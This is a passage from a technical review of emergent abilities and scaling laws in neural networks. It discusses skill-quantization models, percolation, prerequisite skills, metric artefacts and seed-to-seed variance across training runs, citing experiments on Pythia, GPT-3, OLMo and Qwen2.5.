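Nam and colleagues compared their formulas with a real two-layer network, which has to learn the skills rather than having them built in. They fitted one constant for each resource, using networks trained on a single skill. Learning was 22 times slower than in the simplified model, and each skill needed about 800 examples and four hidden units. With those constants fixed, the formulas predicted when each of five skills would emerge as training time, data or network size increased. The network took longer than predicted to master a skill completely. Results for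 network size varied widely between runs because the network occasionally learned a rare skill instead of a common one. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, also learned the five skills at times proportional to k^(α+1).

Predicting four later skills from the first is impressive, but it requires knowing all the frequencies in advance. Nam and colleagues also note that their model can't capture complex interactions between skills.

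### Real text

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a series of public language models all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text. They recorded the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters excluding embeddings, on each of about 10 million test tokens. The mean loss of the first six models followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083, close to Kaplan's 0.076. The largest model did not fit the power law, and they left it out when measuring the exponent. It may have had too little training data for its size, since all the models trained on the same amount.

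Individual tokens fit the theory much less well. The distribution of their losses lacked the two peaks it would have if every token depended on one skill, so that its loss was either a or b. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and most of the mean came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 0.1 and 3 percent. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes.

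Michaud and colleagues interpret this to mean that most tokens depend on several skills, each learned at a different scale. They call this "polygenic", the genetics term for traits that many genes influence. This interpretation saves the hypothesis but makes it harder to test, because almost any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of enough small steps. They acknowledge that assuming a smooth underlying process might be simpler, and call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest". Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run per model size. Checking this would require repeated runs with different random seeds.

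They also tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose loss depended on the network's parameters in a similar way. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. If group sizes reflect skill frequencies, they should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −(α+1), or −1.08 for α = 0.083. The measured exponent was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

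This is a weak test. The value 0.083 describes the whole loss, while α in the theory describes only the part above the floor. Hoffmann's formula does separate out a floor, and its refitted parameter exponent of 0.348 would imply −1.35. The measurement is compatible with both.

A further question is why skill frequencies should follow a power law at all. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, offers a possible reason. He pictures the possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions and links neighbouring points at random, where a link means that the same function works for both. At a critical density of links, the linked points form clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster can serve as a skill. In six or more dimensions this gives α = 1, well above the exponents that researchers have measured for language models. (Brill counts a model's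 effective degrees of freedom, and leaves open how these relate to parameters.)

At higher densities, one giant cluster dominates. The network then improves by approximating a single function more finely, and the loss can follow a power law without any discrete skills. We would therefore expect a smooth power law with or without skill thresholds, so observing one is only weak evidence about whether they exist.

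### A law for limited data

The quantization model has been more useful as a source of formulas. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who have plenty of compute but a fixed supply of text, and so train on the same text repeatedly. Hoffmann's formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so extra data should reduce the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the 2026 paper's experiments, larger models benefited more.

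This is what the skill-learning picture suggests. A small model has no room for the skills that additional text would teach it. If size and data each limit the number of skills, then the number learned is roughly the smaller of the two limits. Their formula, SoftQ, replaces this sharp minimum with a gradual one:

L(N,U) = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the limit switches between model size and unique text. The reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α) when text is unlimited and to U^(−α/(1+α)) when model size is unlimited. Both exponents are those of the quantization model.

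Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. They fitted the formulas to the three smaller amounts of text and used them to predict the loss at 400 million tokens. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Hoffmann's formula, which has the same number of fitted constants. SoftQ also fitted another team's results much better than Hoffmann's formula did.

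The formula's success supports the idea that size and data jointly limit what a model learns. It provides little evidence about thresholds, because the formula is smooth and a theory of gradual learning could produce the same bottleneck. The constants also call for caution, because this fit puts the floor at 0.306, while the refitted Hoffmann curve puts it at 1.82. The text and tokenizer differ, but a gap this wide suggests that these small runs cannot determine the floor.

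*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to networks whose design prevents them from expressing some of the skills. The loss is still approximately a power law in model size with the same exponent α, and only the coefficient and possibly the floor change. A network could therefore lack a whole class of skills and still have a regular scaling curve.

### Scaling collapse

The most precise evidence that loss has no large jumps comes from comparing entire training runs. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes, each on its compute-optimal number of tokens. They subtracted an estimated floor from every loss curve, then rescaled the curve so that both the training compute and the remaining loss equalled 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves for all sizes lay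 almost exactly on top of one another.

When the learning rate declined to zero during training, as is common in practice, the rescaled curves agreed very closely. For up to about half of the run, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the original curves of identical models that started from different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It happens partly because they divided each curve by its own final loss, which cancels much of the random variation in that run.

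They prove that such a collapse is possible only if the compute-optimal curve, minus the floor, is a power law. A jump of δ at a threshold changes the constant in the loss formula from E + δ below the threshold to E above it. No single value could be subtracted for models on both sides, so the curves would separate instead of collapsing.

The method is also sensitive to small irregularities. In one comparison, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network width instead of adjusting it properly. The final losses of the smaller networks were almost unchanged, but their rescaled curves no longer matched. In another, they increased training data somewhat too fast with model size. This barely worsened the scaling law, but it also stopped the rescaled curves from matching. A threshold with a comparable effect on the loss would presumably have caused a visible mismatch too.

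But the experiments covered a narrow range of compute. The transformers had only about 10 million to 80 million parameters and learned to predict image data or chess moves, not ordinary text. Data grew roughly in proportion to model size, so this eightfold range in parameters spans less than a factor of 100 in compute. Qiu and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept. They also estimated the floor from the same runs, so it would include the δ of any capability whose threshold lay above that range. A perfect collapse among small models therefore doesn't guarantee that the next larger model will fall on the same curve.

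The result also applies only to total loss, so it limits the size of jumps but doesn't rule out small ones. If learning three-digit addition lowers the loss by 0.00002, a network could go from getting every sum wrong to getting every sum right without disturbing the collapse. In the quantization model, a task should improve abruptly if it needs one skill or several with neighbouring ranks, and gradually if its skills are spread widely through the sequence.

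Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. With α = 0.348, learning a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times the data and about 5.5 times the parameters, or 55 times the compute. This assumes that skills are independent, so a network learns them in order of frequency, most frequent first. Michaud and colleagues think a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, could be more realistic.

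## What determines where a threshold lies

If all skills were independent, how often each one is useful would largely determine when a network learns it. But many abilities combine several skills, and some skills build on others. As a result, an ability can appear much later than it would if only frequency mattered, or many abilities can appear at about the same time.

### Composition

Suppose a task takes m steps, such as the column additions and carries in a long sum. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability q^m.

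In the table, a tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate on each step. The numbers are invented, but they show how steady progress on the steps affects the whole task:

| Training compute, relative to the smallest model | One step right | All 10 steps right | All 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 10 | 75% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 87.5% | 26% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 93.8% | 52% | 14% |
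| 10,000 | 96.9% | 73% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 98.4% | 85% | 62% |

Nothing special happens between the third model and the fourth, but a researcher who tried the 30-step task on the three smallest models would probably conclude that they lacked the ability.

When the error rate ε = 1 − q is small, the success rate q^m is approximately e^(−mε), which reaches one half at about ε = 0.69/m. If ε falls with compute as C^(−s), the compute needed to reach that success rate is proportional to m^(1/s). In the table s is 0.30, so a task with twice as many steps needs ten times the compute.

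However, on a logarithmic compute axis, extra steps mostly shift the curve to the right and hardly make it steeper. Whether the task has 10 steps or 30, going from 10 to 90 percent success requires the per-step error rate to fall about 20-fold, which in this example takes more than a 10,000-fold increase in compute. So composition explains a long flat stretch near zero better than it explains a sudden rise.

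Okawa and colleagues (2023) and Arora and Goyal (2023) both attribute sudden learning to composition, the former in image-generating models and the latter in language models. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as explanations of emergent abilities.

If a task has m steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, then h_k in the piecewise model is 1 − q^m, which has no exact threshold. A forecaster who can measure q on each step could in principle predict performance on the whole task while its score is still near zero. But real errors may not be independent. If a model's errors all fall on the same few questions, it completes the whole task with probability q, and the flat stretch near zero disappears. The steps may also differ in difficulty. With nine steps at 99 percent and one at 20 percent, the success rate is 18 percent,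 and further progress depends almost entirely on the weak step.

The same formula applies when a test accepts an answer only if every token is correct, as lecture slides from Stanford (2026) show. Giving partial credit on such a test can remove the apparent threshold, but it would not help someone who needs the sum to be right.

### Percolation

Percolation theory describes what happens when points are linked at random. Once the number of links passes a critical value, many small clusters merge into one that contains a large share of all the points. Brill applied the theory to skill frequencies, and Lubana and colleagues used it to predict when a neural network would begin to generalize.

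Researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 descriptive properties, both divided equally among ten classes. Any property in a class suits any noun in the same class, but the training sentences contain only 15 percent of the valid pairs. To recognize the rest as valid, the network has to work out which words belong to the same class.

Shared properties make it possible to infer that an unobserved pair of words is acceptable. If "lawyer" and "student" both appear with "tall", and "student" also appears with "tired", then "tired lawyer" is probably acceptable too. In a graph that links every observed pair, a path runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "student" to "tired".

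The critical number of links follows from a short calculation. Let a class have E nouns and K properties, and let the network have seen each pair with probability p. A noun then has links to about pK properties, and each of those has links to about pE nouns. Going from a noun to its properties and on to other nouns therefore reaches about p²EK nouns. If this number is below 1, the chain of connections soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing. The critical value is

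p = 1/√(EK), which corresponds to p × EK = √(EK) links

With 90 nouns and 1,800 properties per class, about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs are enough. Just above the critical value, the share of points in the largest cluster grows from zero in proportion to how far p exceeds that value, which is a kink rather than a jump in the piecewise model.

Each training step shows the network more pairs. If the number of nouns is fixed, the amount of training needed should therefore grow as the square root of the number of properties.

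For about the first 10,000 training steps of the experiment, the network's accuracy at matching properties to nouns stayed a little above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. It then climbed to between 30 and 35 percent. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorizing observed pairs could have produced at most 20 percent, so the network must have been generalizing.

Lubana and colleagues then varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 and divided the training time by different powers of that number to find the power that made the curves line up. For matching properties to nouns, the transitions lined up with an exponent of 0.5, as the theory predicts. For unscrambling the words of descriptive sentences, the exponent was 1.5. Doubling the number of properties therefore multiplies the training needed to reach the transition by 1.4 for matching and by 2.8 for unscrambling.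 They don't explain the larger exponent, which rose to about 2 when they doubled the number of nouns, while the exponent for matching stayed at 0.5.

Even for matching, the theory explains how the transition moves better than where it lies. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described a noun. At that rate, the 4,000 or so pairs needed across all ten classes would appear within about 130 steps, far sooner than 10,000. If the network learns a pair only after it has appeared four times, the number Lubana and colleagues assume when estimating the effect of memorization, the critical point moves to about 7,000 steps. But the predicted exponent also rises from 0.5 to about 0.85, because each pair is repeated less often when there are more pairs. Percolation is therefore a plausible mechanism, but the simple version does not predict both the position and the exponent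 correctly.

### Prerequisites

In the same experiment, several tasks improved almost together. The network began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps it learned which subjects, verbs and objects can occur together, and its accuracy on this rose from almost zero to almost perfect. Soon afterwards it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words, including on measures that gave partial credit. The total loss fell more smoothly than the losses on the separate tasks.

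Lubana and colleagues include this pattern in their definition of emergence, calling a capability emergent only if several tasks improve abruptly together, just as the network learns some general regularity in the data. But timing alone can't show that one skill depends on another, since a network might learn two unrelated things at once.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested dependence more directly by training a small network on three parity tasks at once. Two tasks used separate pairs of bits, and the third used all four bits. A network can solve the third by combining its answers to the first two, which is much easier than learning four-bit parity from scratch. Accuracy on the third task began to rise only when the network had mastered the other two. The network took much longer to learn the third task when it used four unrelated bits instead, which is good evidence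 that the network had reused what it had already learned.

Liu and colleagues model skills that depend on other skills by multiplying each skill's learning rate by a factor that is zero while any prerequisite is missing and one when the network has mastered them all. In one simulation, skill 3 required skill 2, which required skill 1. Skill 3 was the most frequent and skill 1 the least, but the network learned skill 1 first and skill 3 last, so a rare prerequisite can delay a common skill.

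### The Domino model

Networks can also learn skills one at a time when no skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, instead of the expected factor of about ten, and rapid progress on it began just after the network finished learning the common one.

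The likely cause is how the training algorithm sets its step size. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient, the calculated effect of that parameter on the loss. A rare skill contributes a small gradient, so the network learns it slowly. Sign gradient descent changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only for direction. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines the direction of nearly every change. Once the network has learned that skill, the skill's gradient vanishes, and the network learns the next one in full-sized steps. Adam, a widely used algorithm that also rescales its steps, behaves somewhere between the two.

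The Domino model is the extreme version of this. It assumes that each skill is far more frequent than the next, and that every skill takes the same time t_0 to learn once the previous one is complete. The n-th skill is complete after time n × t_0. Frequency alone sets the order, and no skill requires another, despite the model's name.

This changes the predicted thresholds considerably. In the quantization model, the time to learn the n-th skill grows as n^(α+1), so with α = 0.348 the hundredth skill takes about 500 times as long as the first. In the Domino model, it takes 100 times as long. The Domino model also predicts equal exponents for data and parameters, which is closer to the refitted Hoffmann values than the quantization model's prediction is. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their model fully describes scaling. In their tests on 500 parity tasks, the best Adam settings generally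 gave exponents between the two models' predictions.

### How one prerequisite can move the total

Many skills may share a prerequisite. Suppose that skill frequencies follow the quantization model with α = 0.5, and that a network learns one skill at a time, as in the Domino model. Suppose also that one in ten of the skills ranked between 100 and 1,000 cannot be learned until the network has the 1,000th skill. When the network learns that skill, it can start learning 90 others that it would otherwise have learned already.

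The loss from all skills beyond rank n is proportional to n^(−0.5), which is 0.100 for n = 100 and 0.032 for n = 1,000. The overdue skills account for a tenth of the difference, or 0.007. Just after the network learns the prerequisite, its reducible loss is 0.032 + 0.007 = 0.039 in these units, and learning the overdue skills removes 18 percent of it. The next 90 skills in the ordinary sequence would remove only about 4 percent, because they are rarer.

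The network still has to learn the 90 skills one after another, and it had learned 910 by then, so the drop takes about 10 percent more training. A laboratory that increased compute tenfold between runs would see what looked like a single jump.

Neither Lubana's experiment nor Liu's measured an effect like this on a large model's total loss, and the smooth curves described earlier suggest it is uncommon at the scales tested. One reason may be that a skill needed by many others is usually useful in its own right, so it comes up often in training and the network learns it early, as with grammar in Lubana's language. A large, late drop in total loss would require a prerequisite that is rare or difficult but still necessary for many common skills.

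A benchmark average can jump even if only some of its tests depend on the same skill. If 8 of 20 equally weighted tests require a skill, and a model's score on each of the 8 rises by 30 points when it acquires that skill, the average rises by 12 points. Learning to answer in a multiple-choice format could have this effect.

### Why thresholds move

The mechanisms above suggest several reasons why GPT-3 and LaMDA models began to do arithmetic at such different amounts of compute.

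A threshold's location depends partly on the training data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn addition, doubling the share of addition in the text halves the number of tokens required, while barely changing the average loss.

Variety in the training data matters as well as frequency. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on a variant of linear regression to study how long they take to learn sparse attention, a pattern in which a network draws on only a few of the earlier tokens. Longer sequences and more diverse data delayed this learning, while repetition could speed it up, and the timing followed power laws. A model could therefore need quite different amounts of training to reach the same threshold on two corpora of the same size.

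The training algorithm also affects where a threshold lies. In a simplified model with two skills, Liu and colleagues found that the time plain gradient descent needs to learn the rarer skill is roughly inversely proportional to that skill's frequency. With sign gradient descent, learning the rarer skill never took much more than twice as long as learning the common one, however rare it was.

A network's architecture can also reduce the time needed to learn a set of skills. In the Domino model, n skills are learned one at a time, each using all the parameters. If each skill instead had its own equal share of the parameters, it would be learned √n times more slowly, because learning speed under sign gradient descent is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters available. But all n skills would be learned at once, so the whole set would take 1/√n of the time, making learning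 ten times faster for 100 skills. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99 percent of the time. Ordinary networks learned the two tasks in sequence, while divided networks learned them in parallel and finished sooner. The method is hard to apply to language because nobody knows in advance how to divide it into skills.

### When equal loss means equal ability

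Thresholds might be more stable when measured in pretraining loss than in compute. Du and colleagues found evidence for this, but only in models trained on a single mixture of text. It is still unclear which parts of the training recipe can vary without changing the level of ability that corresponds to a given loss.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the essential condition is to keep the pretraining data fixed. They rely mainly on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models trained on the same data had equal capabilities when they had equal loss, even if they differed in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer.

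In their own experiment, Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. On several easy tests, including one of school science questions, both designs followed the same trend when accuracy was plotted against loss.

If this holds generally, a better architecture lowers the compute needed to reach a threshold but doesn't change the loss at which the threshold lies. A design that reached every loss with half the compute would also reach every threshold with half the compute. In the 2026 experiments, the design with normalization before each layer's main computation scaled better over the sizes tested, so it should also acquire abilities with less compute.

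But this check provides little evidence about emergent abilities. The models had between 4 million and 134 million parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose tests on which models that small already do better than chance. This excluded any ability that appears only in much larger models.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Total loss is a sum, so models with different sets of skills can have the same total. Liu and colleagues simulated 40 skills competing for 10 parameters and found that the training algorithm influenced which skills the model learned. One algorithm, Lion, tended to learn a skill either completely or not at all, and sometimes learned a rare skill while neglecting a common one. The simulation was highly simplified, and such differences may average out in broad tests of real models, but they could still matter for a single rare ability.

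Even the advocates of the correspondence do not expect it to hold once the data change. Lourie and colleagues state this as a limitation of their method but did not test it. It fits the earlier paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho, in which the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse the ranking of two training corpora. It also follows from the arithmetic example, where extra practice makes addition appear earlier while barely changing the average loss.

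Even models pretrained on the same data can have the same pretraining loss but different abilities, because later training changes what a model can do after that loss is fixed, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate. A loss threshold measured before this later training may therefore be too pessimistic for the finished model, which could show the same ability at a higher pretraining loss.

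## Apparent jumps caused by metrics and by random variation between runs

Claims of emergent abilities usually rest on a plot of test scores with one trained model at each size. Such a plot can show a jump even if nothing about the models changes suddenly with scale. The scoring rule may make gradual improvement look abrupt, or neighbouring points may differ partly by chance, because training the same model twice can give different results.

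### The argument from metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many emergent abilities come from the scoring rule. They take emergence to mean a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. Their argument has four steps:

- As models grow, their loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly.
- The probability of getting a token right, p = e^(−loss), therefore rises smoothly.
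- Many tests give credit only if all m tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, the score is about p^m, as it is for a task with m steps.
- Tests have too few questions to register very low scores, and researchers have few large models to compare. Small models therefore seem to score zero, and the whole rise seems to happen between two neighbouring models.

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.35 when p is 0.9 and 0.90 when p is 0.99. The expected number of wrong tokens, 10 × (1 − p), is 5, 1 and 0.1 respectively. At p = 0.5, the model would probably get no answers right on a test of 100 questions. A researcher would need about 3,100 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

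Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. But if a model samples its answer, its chance of producing the exact answer to a given question is e^(−total loss on that answer), whether or not errors are independent. When questions differ in difficulty, average accuracy is higher than e^(−average total loss per answer).

The weaker premise is that loss on the answer falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws, but those laws describe average loss over all kinds of text, and an average can hide a sudden drop on a few tokens. The premise therefore needs to be checked for each task.

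### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

The arithmetic tests used four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Performance improved gradually with model size on this measure.

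On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^m predicts. The largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest, so even a gradual rise between them would look like a jump.

BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, allowed a broader check. Two of its 39 preferred metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed by hand. One metric gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these metrics, because a metric that most tasks use will account for most emergent abilities anyway.

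Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA models. They took tasks on which multiple-choice accuracy had improved suddenly, and found that the sudden improvements disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Finally, they created emergent abilities on purpose in image models. As small networks that compress and reconstruct images grew, their average error fell steadily, but the number of images they reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single images, but abruptly when they had to classify several correctly to get any credit.

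The effect also occurs in recent models. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, gave a group of language models a task whose answer had several fields. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single system did well, while partial-credit scores rose smoothly.

These results show that a metric can create a jump, and that it probably did so in GPT-3's arithmetic, but not that every reported jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that some could come from real breaks in a scaling law.

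### Abilities that stay abrupt

Du and colleagues tested whether changing the metric would remove the threshold they had found in pretraining loss. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and then with the Brier score. All three measures began to improve at about the same loss. A continuous metric removes jumps caused by scoring each answer as right or wrong, but it does not remove a threshold at which the probability of the correct answer itself begins to rise.

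*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a different objection. People often care about the nonlinear metric because it determines whether a model is useful. A program that fails its tests because of one wrong character may be useless, and the share of programs that pass has no obvious smooth substitute. Researchers may also find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, when it is too late to predict it.

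This is a good objection to calling such jumps unreal, but a jump that matters to users can still be predictable. If p rises smoothly and researchers measure it in small models, they can forecast a sharp rise in exact answers. It is hard to know in advance which smooth quantity to measure.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, it gets the question right. A larger model that gives them 0.20 and 0.30 gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the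 probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

### Learning the multiple-choice format

Some jumps on multiple-choice tests reflect a real new skill, matching answers to letters, that is less interesting than the one the test is supposed to measure. In the usual format, a model is given options labelled A to D and must answer with a letter. In the cloze format, the evaluator shows only the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. A model can assign the highest probability to the correct option in the cloze format and still be unable to connect that option with its letter.

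*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared the formats during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, which has 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, the model's score with lettered options stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, but its cloze score was above chance long before that. Someone who looked only at the lettered scores would have concluded that the model learned the subjects much later than it did.

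The same pattern appeared across 15 finished models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance when answering with letters but above chance in the cloze format. The cloze format understates the ability of strong models. Llama3-70B scored 93.7 percent with letters and 69.0 percent in the cloze format.

Gu and colleagues recommend running both versions and reporting the higher score. This removes the long flat stretch but can add a kink where the lettered score rises above the cloze score.

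The format effect may explain part of what Du and colleagues found, because evaluators nearly always use lettered options for MMLU. A model that had not learned to use the letters would spread its probability evenly over them, so its Brier score would be flat too. But the format effect cannot explain the threshold on GSM8K, which has no answer options.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Whatever the metric, a single model may not be typical of its size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, with 250 seeds per size for a counting task and 200 for addition. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The addition models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on sums of 40 digits.

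At many sizes, the addition models split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and a cluster that mostly failed, with few models in between. A curve plotted from one run per size therefore depends heavily on luck. On the counting task, with the same data and training settings, accuracy jumped between neighbouring sizes with seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line with seed 205.

As the addition models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high at a certain size, while average accuracy and the share of runs that scored above 20 percent changed more gradually. Two clusters of runs would produce this pattern, because the most common result switches roughly when half the runs succeed, even if the share of successes has only moved from 45 to 55 percent.

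The runs also formed clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so the clusters are not an artefact of exact-match scoring.

The first appearance of highly successful addition models was the one change that was abrupt across the whole population of runs. These models first appeared at three layers when each layer had eight attention heads, and at two heads per layer when there were six layers. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on.) Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

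With the number of layers fixed, average counting accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among the runs that scored above 50 percent, accuracy rose throughout, so the average dipped because a smaller share of runs reached that level.

The average across runs can also rise abruptly. In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary. The researchers varied the share of other training sentences that favoured the correct rule. When that share reached 10 percent, average accuracy on questions that distinguish the rules jumped from near zero to about 80 percent, although some of the 80 runs still scored zero. Here the probability of success itself rose steeply, but with changes in the data mix rather than in scale.

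### A partial test on Qwen2.5

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

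When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, below the 25 percent expected from chance, because they did not give a valid answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at chance or above. Once the share passed 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The loss on MMLU also showed two clusters at 10 percent, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss for the same models had only one peak.

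A 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on the 10 percent mixture scored around chance or better every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two. The extra training could explain some of the difference.

The experiment only partly resembles full pretraining. Most of each network came from the same original run, so the copies shared nearly everything the original had learned. They were relearning an ability they had lost, from data with a far higher share of test-like questions than ordinary pretraining text. The clusters differed mainly in their grasp of the answer format and less in their knowledge of the subjects. The result shows that chance can determine whether a language model acquires a format under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in pretraining from scratch.

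### Full pretraining runs

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from ten complete pretraining runs of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence without its last token, and had to supply that token. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at quite different points in training.

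Even the probability of the correct token changed abruptly. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive saved versions of the model, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues traced the rise to attention heads. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version just after the rise into the version just before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

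These were single questions, and a model learned different questions of the same kind at different times, so its average score on a long test would rise more gradually. The abilities were also basic and the models small. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models learn harder abilities the same way.

Other repeated runs look much steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced a set of ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, describes training as largely stable, with some exceptions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many individual benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial parameters differed.

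These findings are compatible, because an average over many abilities can be stable while each ability varies. Evidence from the largest models is missing. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that repeating large runs with new seeds is too expensive, and proposes measuring the variation among the last few saved versions of one run instead. This can reasonably estimate ordinary noise, but it would miss a second cluster because every version comes from the same run.

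### The step as a probability

If chance decides whether a run acquires a capability, h_k in the piecewise model becomes the probability that the run lacks it. Let π_k(C) be the probability that a run with compute C acquires capability k. Averaged over many runs, the loss is

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ) + Σ δ_k × (1 − π_k(C))

In any single run, capability k adds either δ_k or nothing. If runs acquire the capability at random times, as in the Pythia experiments, π_k(C) is the share of runs that acquire it before training ends.

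Suppose that a model scores 80 on some test if it has an ability and 0 if it does not, and that the chance of acquiring the ability rises with compute as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Relative compute | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 24 | 0 |
| 100 | 60% | 48 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 72 | 80 |

The average rises steadily, but no model scores 24 or 48. A laboratory that trained one model at each scale would have a 15 percent chance of seeing the ability appear at 10 and remain in all larger models, a 34 percent chance of seeing this at 100, and a 23 percent chance at 1,000. In about a quarter of such series, the ability would appear in one model and be missing from a larger one. Careful laboratories using identical methods could therefore report thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

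A minimum capacity still causes a step in the average curve. If π_k is zero below some scale and jumps to π_0 there, the average loss drops by π_0 × δ_k. This is a small fraction of the full step δ_k when only a few percent of runs succeed at first. The drop is also easy to miss, because if one run in ten succeeds, a researcher needs 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

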